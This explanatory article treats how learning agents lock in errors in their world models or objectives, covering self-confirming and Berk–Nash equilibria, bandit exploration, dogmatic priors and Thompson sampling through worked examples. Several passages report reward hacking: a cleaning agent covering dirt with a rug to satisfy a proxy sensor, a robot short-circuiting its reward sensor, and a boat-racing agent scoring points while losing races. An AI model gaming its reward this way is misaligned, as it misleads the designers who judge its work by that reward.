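# How a learning agent's own choices can hide errors in its objective or world model

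## What does it mean for a learning agent to confirm its own error?

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes what follows, and uses the observations to choose better actions later. The description fits a warehouse robot, a program that sets prices, or a language model that operates software for its user, and economists apply it to people, firms and governments as well. Such an agent differs from a student with a fixed textbook in one important way: its own actions determine much of what it gets to see. If it starts with a mistaken belief, that belief can steer it away from the observations that would correct the mistake. ("Belief" here means an estimate that the agent stores and acts on, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

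Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross a building every night, either by a short route through a door or a long route around the outside. On the first night it pushes the door, which sticks, and the robot wrongly records the door as locked. From then on it takes the long route, which works every time, as the robot predicted. After a thousand nights, its record holds a thousand successful predictions about the long route and one observation of the door. The robot can't discover its error from these trips because none of them test whether the door is locked.

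Software agents get into the same position. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent that calls an online service, gets no answer several times because the service is briefly overloaded, and writes in its memory that the service has failed. In later sessions the agent reads the note and avoids the service, so it never sees it working again. They call this a self-reinforcing error. An agent can escape such an error by testing the belief again. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants in control of a simulated body on an island for thirty hours, with text files as their long-term memory. One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried again from a greater height, and the rock stayed where the agent put it.

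### The loop from belief to data

The mechanism is a loop in which the agent chooses an action based on its beliefs, the action determines which data arrive, and the agent updates its beliefs on those data before it acts again. Much of classical statistics has no such loop. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguish between learning from exogenous data, which don't depend on the learner's actions, and learning from endogenous data, which do. With exogenous data, a wrong belief doesn't affect which data arrive, so the agent keeps receiving evidence against it.

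PredPol was a program that predicted where crime would occur so that police could patrol there. In discussing it, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) contrasts crime with earthquakes, quoting the observation that seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it happens. But police officers discover crimes where they patrol. If a program sends them to one neighbourhood and then learns from what they discover, its crime record grows partly because they were there. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that in a mathematical model, such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that the public reports weaken this effect but do not remove it. Changing the inputs does remove it in their model, and the system can then learn the true rate.

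In lending, the share of outcomes that nobody observes can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 loan applications to the company LendingClub from 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans and rejected the other 337,277 applications, and nobody observed whether those applicants would have repaid. LendingClub's minimum credit score that year was 660, and none of the 180,903 applications below it (46% of the total) led to a loan. If the minimum was too strict, the company could not learn this from its repayment records, however many it collected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes the same gap in school admissions and in medicine, where only patients who underwent the test have a final diagnosis.

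### The basic terms

An agent's *world model* predicts what will follow from each action, such as the probability that a push will open the door. Its *objective* is what it is trying to bring about. Designers often supply the objective as a reward, a number that the agent receives as it acts and whose total it tries to maximize.

An agent usually has several candidate world models. The set of all the candidates it can consider is its *model class*. When the agent has to learn its objective, the same term covers the set of candidate reward functions. The agent gives each candidate a probability, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that predicted the data well and lower the others. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. *Exploration* means taking an action for what the agent may learn from it, when another action currently looks better. The cleaning robot would explore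 if it pushed the door again on a night when the long route looked quicker.

One more quantity is needed to state what happens when every candidate is wrong. The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a model's predicted probabilities fit the true ones, and it is zero when they match. For a coin whose true probability of heads is p, and a model that puts it at q, the formula is

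KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Esponda and Pouzo take a fair coin, so p = 0.5, and a learner who considers only four values of q: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For q = 0.6, the two terms of the divergence are −0.091 and 0.112, which add up to about 0.020. The divergence is larger for the other candidates, at 0.087 for 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9. As the flips accumulate, the posterior therefore concentrates on 0.6. If 100 flips give 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3 by nearly 800 to 1, although both values are wrong and the learner's own data show the correct proportion.

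### Three causes of a lasting error

The coin learner and the cleaning robot both end up confident and wrong, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one would not help the other. An error in an agent's objective can last for a third reason.

**The agent never collects the revealing data.** This is what happens to the robot. Its model class is adequate because it includes the hypothesis that the door opens, but the posterior gives that hypothesis too little weight. The weight stays low because the robot's route never leads it to push the door. A few successful pushes would correct the error.

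**The agent collects the data, but no model in its class can express what they show.** Suppose a caretaker locks the door at nine in the evening and unlocks it at nine in the morning, and every candidate in the robot's model class gives the door a single fixed probability of opening. If the robot pushes the door at every hour of the day for a year, it will become very sure that the door opens half the time, but it will never learn to come when the door is unlocked. Here the model class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the truth. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, give the exact condition, which is that no single model in the class has the right probabilities for every available action. The condition has to cover every available action because a model can be exactly right about the actions the agent usually takes and wrong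 about all the others.

The robot's actions still determine which wrong model fits best in this case. A robot that tries the door only at night will conclude that it never opens, and one that tries it only by day will conclude that it always does. When this process settles, it reaches what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent acts optimally according to the models that best fit the data its actions produce.

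Language-model agents seldom carry an explicit list of models, but something similar can happen when they explain their own failures. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay that way and sees the system refuse. In its explanation, the agent leaves out the rule and blames the order of its steps, so it stores the advice to reorder them and retry.

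**An agent's data can be correct without showing whether its objective is the intended one.** The 2026 paper *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a small simulated room in which an agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts every square that does not look dirty, including covered ones. This count is a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended objective, which is to get the dirt into the bin. An agent that covers the dirt receives the reward it expected. Its world model can be right in every detail, including the dirt under the rug, but none of its observations show that the designers intended something else.

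More experience of the same kind may not help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether it is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is faulty. Both hypotheses predict the same readings for every action the robot could take, so it cannot distinguish them by trying more actions unless it also gets further information about what its designers want.

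One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine that the agent could see the result of every possible action without having to take it. This would correct the error of the robot that never retries the door. But the robot with the fixed-probability models would be as wrong as before, and the agent with the rug would learn more about rugs without correcting its error.

In practice, a false belief can have much the same effect as a misspecified model class. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) distinguishes doubt about which model in a set is correct from doubt about whether the set contains a correct model. But Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplication, so a model with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero regardless of the data. An agent that rules out the truth completely therefore behaves as if its class had never contained it. Partly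 for this reason, Liao and colleagues worry about memories that keep one conclusion and discard the rest. Such an agent needs both new evidence for the discarded explanation and a way to bring that explanation back.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theory has an exact account of the case of missing data. Esponda and Pouzo trace part of its background to the economist Frank Hahn, who proposed in 1973 that an economy is in equilibrium when new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. The theory may still be false. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines precisely how this can happen in a game. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be false about situations that never arise. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory,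 requires players to be right about those situations too. Formenti credits Pierpaolo Battigalli with introducing the idea of self-confirming equilibrium independently in 1987, under the name "conjectural equilibrium".

The definition was made for several players, but it also applies to a single agent. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020) uses the term "self-confirming biased beliefs" to describe a lone learner who thinks an option is bad and therefore never samples it. This can happen without any bad luck if the learner starts with a false belief.

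*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example of how convincing such a belief can look. An international agency sets policy for two countries and wants to maximize their total welfare. It can have both countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor or have both insist on competition. Each unit of investment is worth three in total under monopoly and four under competition. The agency has always chosen monopoly. Occasionally one government refuses to go along, and the investor moves everything to the other country, leaving the refusing country with nothing. From these episodes, the agency's statisticians conclude that competition brings a welfare of zero. Their figure is accurate for a country that refuses alone, but the agency is deciding whether both countries should insist on competition, and it has no data on that policy. If both did,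 the investor would keep investing in both, and welfare per country would be four.

The same paper describes a ruler who makes the opposite mistake. This ruler levies high taxes only in wartime, notices that they bring in more revenue, and decides to levy them always. The peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. An agent tests a false belief when the belief leads it to act, but not when the belief keeps it from acting. The errors that survive should therefore lean towards pessimism about whatever the agent has stopped doing. Psychologists and organisation theorists call this the hot stove effect, in which learners who avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but keep their underestimates. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when the learner samples the bad-looking option less often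 rather than giving it up.

An agent can confirm its own error even when its model class is correctly specified. Esponda and Pouzo stress that a player in a self-confirming equilibrium can have a correct model of the game and still hold false beliefs about moves that nobody makes.

### Undetected by whom?

An error can be undetected by the agent, by its designers, or by both. On the simulated island, one agent that Cloos and colleagues studied had written in its notes that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably, and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built poor towers. The researchers could compare it with other agents and edit its memory. When they erased every mention of the belief, the agent's towers grew significantly taller over five one-hour trials. All five trials reused the notes of a single agent, so they show how this belief affected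 its towers but provide little evidence about how common such beliefs are.

Outsiders do not always see more than the agent does. LendingClub's staff, like a credit model trained on the company's records, could not see whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. A police department that judges its prediction program by the crimes its patrols discover misses the same crimes as the program, and both will count each discovery as a success.

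Whether designers notice a wrong objective depends on whether they look at anything besides the reward. Everitt and colleagues recall an agent trained on a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while it lost every race. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but the agent's reward did not reveal it. A designer who reads only the dirt sensor would conclude that the room is clean, and would know less about the rug than the agent does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes of this kind, reports that designers often recognise a badly designed measure of success only afterwards, and advises against trusting a new objective even after extensive experimentation.

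## How can an agent stop exploring while it is still wrong?

The cleaning robot gave up on the door after a single push. A little bad luck early on can lead an agent to make the same mistake even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly, starts without any prejudice and has the truth in its model class.

### An unlucky start

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. Option B gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. That probability is 0.7, so B is better by 0.2 per round on average. The agent doesn't know the probability and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option with the higher expected reward in the current round. When the two are tied, it picks B.

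After s successes and f failures, the agent's estimate for B is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is at least 0.5 as long as failures do not outnumber successes, so the agent starts with B and switches to A as soon as they do. After that, it learns nothing more about B and never goes back.

Let r be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.3 the first trial fails and the agent leaves at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and failures then have to gain one step twice, first to draw level and then to get ahead. Each of those steps has probability r, so

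r = 0.3 + 0.7r².

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. The smaller is correct because successes outnumber failures in the long run, so some agents never leave. The agent therefore has about a 43% chance of permanently abandoning the better option. In 70% of these cases, it leaves after the first trial.

After one failure, the agent's beliefs are still moderate. It estimates B's chance of paying off at 1/3 and gives a probability of 1/4 to B being better than A, but it never tries B again. Early good luck does no lasting harm. If B truly paid off with probability 0.3, the agent might have a good run at first, but it would keep trying B and would be certain to abandon it eventually. Only the pessimistic error persists, as in the hot stove effect.

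### Why an optimal learner may stop too

Unlike the greedy agent, a Bayes-optimal agent takes into account what it could earn later by using what it learns now. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total payoff over all future rounds. It keeps that total finite by discounting, so a payoff counts only δ times as much for each round it is delayed, where δ is a number below 1. An agent with a δ close to 1 is called patient.

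Such an agent will accept an expected loss now to gain information, but only up to a point. Suppose B has failed twice in a row. The agent now estimates B's probability of success at 1/4, so trying B again means an expected immediate loss of 0.25 compared with choosing A. The information from that trial can't be worth more than learning B's true probability exactly. An agent that learned it would switch to B if the probability was above 0.5, for an average gain over the posterior of 1/64 a round. With δ = 0.9, all the later rounds together have nine times the weight of the present one, so the information is worth at most 9/64, or about 0.14. This is less than 0.25, so the agent stops trying B, and it never resumes because choosing A gives it no information about B.

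If B's true success probability is 0.7, its first two tries both fail in 9% of cases, so this optimal agent ends up with the worse option at least that often. By the same calculation, an agent with δ = 0.99 stops trying B after four opening failures at the latest, which happen in 0.8% of cases. A more patient agent makes the mistake less often, but for every δ below 1, there is some run of failures after which giving up is optimal given the agent's beliefs.

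Economists found this problem in the theory of pricing. A seller who doesn't know the demand for a product learns how customers respond to a price by charging it. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* notes that the seller's problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. The answer is in general no, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Rothschild's seller had a finite set of prices, but McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can also remain incomplete when the seller can charge any price in a range. Harrison et al. stress that discounting future payoffs is crucial to McLennan's result.

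Their own example shows that learning can stop while the seller is still in doubt. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. A customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a purchase probability of 0.5.

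Suppose the seller's posterior gives the second curve a probability of 2/3. The price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer is then exactly 1. At that price, a sale is equally likely under both curves, so the posterior stays at 2/3 whether or not the customer buys, and the seller charges 1 again. The seller forgoes 8% of the attainable revenue if the first curve is true and 6% if the second is, and more customers at this price can't reveal which is true. Harrison and colleagues prove that prices can settle at such an uninformative point when the seller looks only one customer ahead. Variants of this rule are in commercial use. A seller who avoids uninformative prices learns the true curve exponentially fast. Two modified rules keep the expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

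A patient planner has more reason to experiment than this seller, but Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* that the value of experimenting vanishes in the limit, so even a quite patient agent ends up doing whatever looks best for a single period. They apply their framework to a central bank that chooses the rate of inflation. The bank can learn from long-run data how unemployment and inflation move together, but not how its own policy affects unemployment. It may keep inflation too high because it believes in a trade-off that doesn't exist, or push inflation to zero because it wrongly believes that no trade-off exists. Either policy can produce the data that the bank expects.

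### Certainty traps

So far, the agent has treated an unknown probability as if it were known to equal its average. But many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) argue that ambiguity aversion tends to stifle exploration.

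Their agent bets each round on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and sees only whether it won. It knows that a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. It considers it equally likely that yellow makes up two thirds, one third or none of the urn. In one version the agent may bet only on black or yellow. Black wins with probability 1/3, and so does yellow on average over the three cases. An agent that doesn't mind ambiguity and cares at all about the future would try yellow, since doing so doesn't lower its expected chance of winning and might reveal a better bet.

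To value a bet, the ambiguity-averse agent takes the expected payoff x under each model, converts it to −e^(−λx), averages these numbers over the models, and converts the average back into a payoff. A larger λ penalizes disagreement among the models more heavily. The models agree about black, so it is worth 0.333 for any λ. Yellow is worth 0.297 at λ = 1 and only 0.106 at λ = 10. Trying yellow therefore means taking a bet the agent values less than black. At λ = 10, trying yellow once and staying with it only if it wins beats black only if δ is above about 0.87.

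A mildly averse agent may still make the trial but give up too soon. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.39, it bets on yellow once and, if it loses, bets on black forever after. If yellow makes up two thirds of the urn, the agent loses the first bet one time in three, and after that loss it wins half as often as it could. The loss lowers its probability for the true composition from 1/3 to 1/6, where it stays because bets on black carry no information about yellow.

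Battigalli and colleagues call the actions that an agent has tested "certainty traps". As the agent repeats an action, it learns that action's odds better but learns nothing more about the odds of the alternatives. If it dislikes unclear odds, which is called ambiguity aversion, the familiar action becomes even more attractive. This is only a tendency, since the same paper reports a counterexample to the conjecture that more ambiguity aversion always makes a wrong final choice more likely.

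### A prior that forbids exploration

A wrong prior can make an agent stop exploring while it is still wrong, even without bad luck or ambiguity aversion. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's model class contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, so it includes the true environment whenever that environment is computable. Its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. AIXI updates this prior on everything it observes and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a theoretical ideal.

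AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI's prior implicitly determines how it explores, and that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. But the prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, but it can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

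Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always take option A". They then define an environment that behaves just as an ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward permanently falls to zero, which they call hell. Their new prior, which they call *dogmatic*, mixes the hell environment and the ordinary prior in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is small. Every computable environment still has a positive probability.

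While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the agent left the policy, it would expect no reward from the hell part and at most 1 from the other part, which has weight ε/(1 + ε). Its expected reward from leaving is therefore below ε, and it stays as long as it expects an average discounted reward above ε from the policy. With ε = 0.01, hell has 99% of the weight, and AIXI will keep to any policy from which it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward.

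If AIXI is rewarded for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, it can be made to follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever on any arm whose average reward is above zero. Its predictions of its own policy's value still converge to the true value. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, it is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

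Including everything computable in the model class therefore doesn't protect an agent from errors caused by missing data. Acting optimally under its own prior doesn't protect it either, because a bad prior can make a very poor policy optimal.

### Are such priors contrived?

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind it unnatural, but it is harder to say what makes a language natural. One proposal is to accept only languages that can run programs from a standard language with little extra code. This test accepts the dogmatic language, which needs only 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. Requiring a short translation in the other direction as well limits how complicated the favoured policy can be, but still allows a policy as simple as "always take option A". Both tests also require someone to choose the standard language.

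The proof depends on the threat being permanent and the agent caring about the future. An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores the threat of hell, and AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally if all the environments they consider are ergodic Markov decision processes, in which they can recover from any mistake, and if they look further and further ahead as time passes.

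However, the agent can stop exploring even if it gives disaster a probability far below 99%. In the choice between options A and B, if it believes that B either pays 0.7 a round on average or leads to zero reward forever, it will stay with A when it gives the second possibility a probability above 2/7, or about 29%. This caution can be reasonable, since some actions do irreversible damage, but an agent that has never taken an action can't tell from its own record whether its caution is justified.

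An agent may therefore stop exploring too soon even without contrived assumptions, though the most extreme conclusion, that a Bayesian agent might follow any policy, does depend on them. The 43% came from a uniform prior, the seller had two ordinary demand curves, and the bettor gave three urns equal weight. The way an agent approximates its posterior can also make it overconfident. *Priors Matter* (2025) discusses this for deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action. Some of these agents explore by setting an optimistic upper bound on each action's value and taking the action with the highest bound. If the bounds are too tight, the agent may never take the best action.

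### Thompson sampling

A Bayes-optimal agent averages over all its models, so a false model with high probability can keep it from ever acting on the true one. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing a single model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. After B fails once, the posterior probability that B is the better option is 1/4, so the agent tries B again with that probability. If the true model has a weight of only 1% and the hell environment has the rest, the agent draws the true model about once in a hundred draws. It then leaves the policy, and the first positive reward rules out the hell environment.

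Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that Thompson sampling works far beyond bandits, including in environments that are random, only partly observable and dependent on the whole past. Their agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon (long enough to cover most of the discounted future), and then draws again. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero, provided that the model class is countable (its members can be put in a numbered list) and that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability.

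The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true environment not falling to zero, so the agent keeps sampling that environment and following its best policy. Any other model that keeps its posterior weight must also predict what the agent observes, both under the true environment's best policy and under the model's own. Eventually, the best policy for any remaining model is nearly the best in the true environment. The agent may never identify the true environment, and it may stay wrong about actions that none of the remaining models recommend, but those errors no longer reduce its reward by much.

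The guarantee sets no time limit, and it concerns averages. In one example, a rewarding path might open at any time, so the agent has to keep checking for it forever and loses some reward with each check. Its mistakes become rarer but never stop. Exploring can also be worse than settling for a nearly optimal choice. Suppose that one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If the agent discounts future reward by a tenth each round, it is Bayes-optimal to stay with the first arm, which loses 1 unit of reward over a hundred rounds compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about fifty arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

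More seriously, an agent that falls into a trap still satisfies the theorem, because when all actions are equally bad, any of them counts as optimal. To show that the average loss per round goes to zero, Leike and colleagues need further conditions, mainly that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so that a late switch to the best policy regains nearly all of the value. The danger of exploring when mistakes are permanent is a separate problem. If the model class leaves out the true environment, the proof no longer applies, because the agent can never sample the one model that would correct it.

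## What happens when the truth is not among the models the agent considers?

The bandit player and AIXI went wrong because they stopped collecting the data that would have revealed their errors. An agent whose model class leaves out the truth can collect data forever and still become certain of something false. Statisticians worked out in the 1960s which false model such an agent ends up with, but at first only for cases where the agent's actions don't affect its data.

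### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, considered a Bayesian learner whose candidate models are all wrong. Berk proved that the posterior eventually puts nearly all its weight on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

To see why, compare two candidates, 1 and 2. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that observation. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches K₂ − K₁, where K₁ and K₂ are the candidates' divergences from the truth. After t observations, the odds have grown by a factor of roughly

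e^(t(K₂ − K₁)).

This is why 100 flips of the fair coin favoured 0.6 over 0.3 by nearly 800 to 1. Only the difference between the divergences matters, so a very bad model is favoured as strongly as a nearly correct one if the alternatives are worse by the same margin.

A bigger class of models doesn't change this unless it includes the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to classes whose members can't be described by a finite list of numbers.

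Several models may tie for the best fit. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. The learner is more than 99.9% sure of 0.75 when heads lead by seven, and equally sure of 0.25 when tails lead by seven. In an endless run of fair flips, both happen infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other. Berk contrasts this with the case where the true model is among those considered and the posterior converges to it.

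### Berk–Nash equilibrium

When an agent acts, the fit of a model depends on what the agent does. Write K(θ, a) for the KL divergence between the true outcome probabilities after action a and the ones that model θ predicts. If the agent takes action a in a share σ(a) of all periods, its data favour the models that minimize the weighted sum

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) K(θ, a).

A model's errors about an action that the agent never takes count for nothing here, and its errors about a rare action count for little. The best-fitting model therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on the model it believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points where the two are in balance. A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the models that meets two conditions:

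1. Every action with σ(a) > 0 gives the highest expected payoff under μ.
2. Every model to which μ gives positive probability minimizes K(θ, σ).

If the class contains the truth, the smallest possible divergence is zero, so the agent's beliefs must match everything it observes. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is then a self-confirming equilibrium. If the data also determine a single prediction for every action, including those the agent never takes, the agent acts as well as if it knew the truth.

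Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists under mild conditions, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. One condition is that the class of models must not treat a possible outcome as impossible. They show what can go wrong otherwise in an example with two actions, A and B, whose true success probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. One of the agent's two models assigns the correct probability to B but zero to A, and the other assigns 1/4 to both. Payoffs are set so that the agent prefers A under the first model and B under the second. A single success with A reduces the first model's probability to zero. From then on the agent chooses B and succeeds three times out of four, but it keeps believing that B's success probability is 1/4, because it has permanently ruled out the only model that is right about B.

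### An agent that overrates its ability

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent chooses how much effort a to put into a task. Its output is

(ability + a) × return + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that ability and return are both truly 1 and that effort costs a²/2. The agent is certain that its ability is 2, and it learns only about the return. One more unit of effort yields the return and costs a, so the agent sets its effort equal to the return it believes in. The best effort is 1.

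Suppose the agent starts with the correct return and so with the best effort. It expects an output of 3 but gets 2 on average. Since it can't doubt its ability, it has to conclude that the return is lower, and a return of 2/3 would account for the data. It reduces its effort to 2/3, which brings output down to 1.667. With an ability of 2, this output implies a return of 0.625, so the agent reduces its effort again. If it judges by its latest data, the following estimates are 0.619 and 0.618. A Bayesian agent pools all its data and moves more slowly, but it ends up at the same point. In general, effort a leads the agent to believe in a return of (1 + a)/(2 + a), and effort stops changing when

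a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0.

The solution is a ≈ 0.618. At this effort, the agent predicts an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, and the true average is 1.618 × 1 = 1.618. The KL divergence is zero, so the agent never sees a sign of error. It started with the right effort and the right return, and moved away from both as it learned.

The agent now earns 1.427 per period after costs. With an effort of 1, it would earn 1.5, which is 0.073 more. But it predicts an output of 1.854 at that effort, when the true output is 2, so it expects the change to reduce its earnings by 0.073.

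Trials at an effort of 1 would reveal the gap of 0.146 in output, but slowly. The average of n trials has a standard error of 1/√n, so the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 190 trials, each of which the agent would consider wasteful. Even then, an agent following Bayes' rule would adjust only the return. The output at an effort of 0.618 implies a return of 0.618 and the output at an effort of 1 implies 0.667, so the agent would settle on a value between the two while remaining certain of its ability. If it had been unsure of its ability as well, the same trials would have corrected both estimates. Output rises by 0.382 when effort rises by 0.382, from 0.618 to 1, so the return must be 1, and ability must then be 1 too.

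### A seller that never settles

The overconfident agent settles at a point where its model fits perfectly. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, which goes back to work by the economist Yaw Nyarko in 1991, the agent never settles and its model doesn't fit perfectly. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20.

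The monopolist believes that average sales at price p are α − βp, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true averages would require α = 42 and β = 4, which lie outside these ranges. The monopolist also believes that the noise in sales is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence at each price is then half the squared error in average sales.

Neither price can be an equilibrium on its own. If the monopolist always charged 2, the only pair in its class that fits sales of 34 would be α = 40 and β = 3. With those values it would expect to sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it would raise the price. If it always charged 10, every pair that fits sales of 2 would predict at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2, for a revenue of at least 53 instead of 20, so it would lower the price.

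In equilibrium, the two prices have to look equally good. Let σ be the share of periods in which the monopolist charges 10. When σ is small, the best-fitting pair is α = 40 and

β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ).

The expected revenues are equal when 2(40 − 2β) = 10(40 − 10β), which gives β = 10/3 and σ = 1/36. Esponda and Pouzo show that the monopolist's behaviour converges with certainty to this frequency, so in the long run it charges the high price, which is the worse one, in one period out of 36. It switches prices because its estimate of β changes, not because it randomizes. After a long run at the low price, the estimate drifts below 10/3 and the high price starts to look better. The monopolist tries the high price, sells far less than it expected, revises β upwards and returns to the low price, and this cycle repeats forever.

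Unlike the overconfident agent, the monopolist has clear evidence that something is wrong. It expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price and sells 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a shortfall that large has a probability of less than one in 500,000 under the monopolist's own model, yet one about that size occurs nearly every time. Bayes' rule doesn't expose the problem because it only compares the candidate models with one another, and they all fit badly. The monopolist would notice only if it separately checked how well its model fits the data.

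An owner who looked only at total revenue would also miss the problem, even though the monopolist loses 2% of the revenue it could earn. In equilibrium, the monopolist expects a revenue of 66.67 at either price, and its true average is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, which is also 66.67. The two match exactly because the best-fitting β makes the errors in sales cancel out when each is weighted by its price, and price times sales is revenue.

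### Why patience does not rescue the agent

Patience made the bandit player's mistake rarer, but it affects an agent's choices only if the agent expects to learn something. In equilibrium, the overconfident agent is certain that its ability is 2 and the return is 0.618. It therefore believes it already knows the average output at every level of effort and sees no value in trying a different one, however much it cares about the future.

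The general result depends on *weak identification*, which means that the models that best fit the agent's data all predict the same outcome probabilities for each action the agent takes. Their predictions for other actions may still differ. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if this condition holds where a patient agent's behaviour settles, then the agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium as defined above, so each action it takes is the best one for the immediate payoff alone.

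When the agent takes one of its usual actions, the surviving models all predict the same outcomes, so no result can shift weight among them and the agent expects to learn nothing more. Some other action might be informative, and judged by the agent's own beliefs, that information can't have negative value. If a patient agent prefers its usual action even after counting the information it might gain from the alternative, it would also prefer that action without counting it. Any equilibrium for a patient agent is therefore also an equilibrium for a short-sighted one. Patience may lead the agent away from some equilibria, when the surviving models make different predictions about an untried action and testing them could be worth the short-term loss, but not from one like the overconfident agent's, where only one model survives.

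When weak identification fails, a patient agent may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo mention a 2017 result by Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack in which forward-looking agents keep seeing a benefit from experimenting in situations where short-sighted agents would settle.

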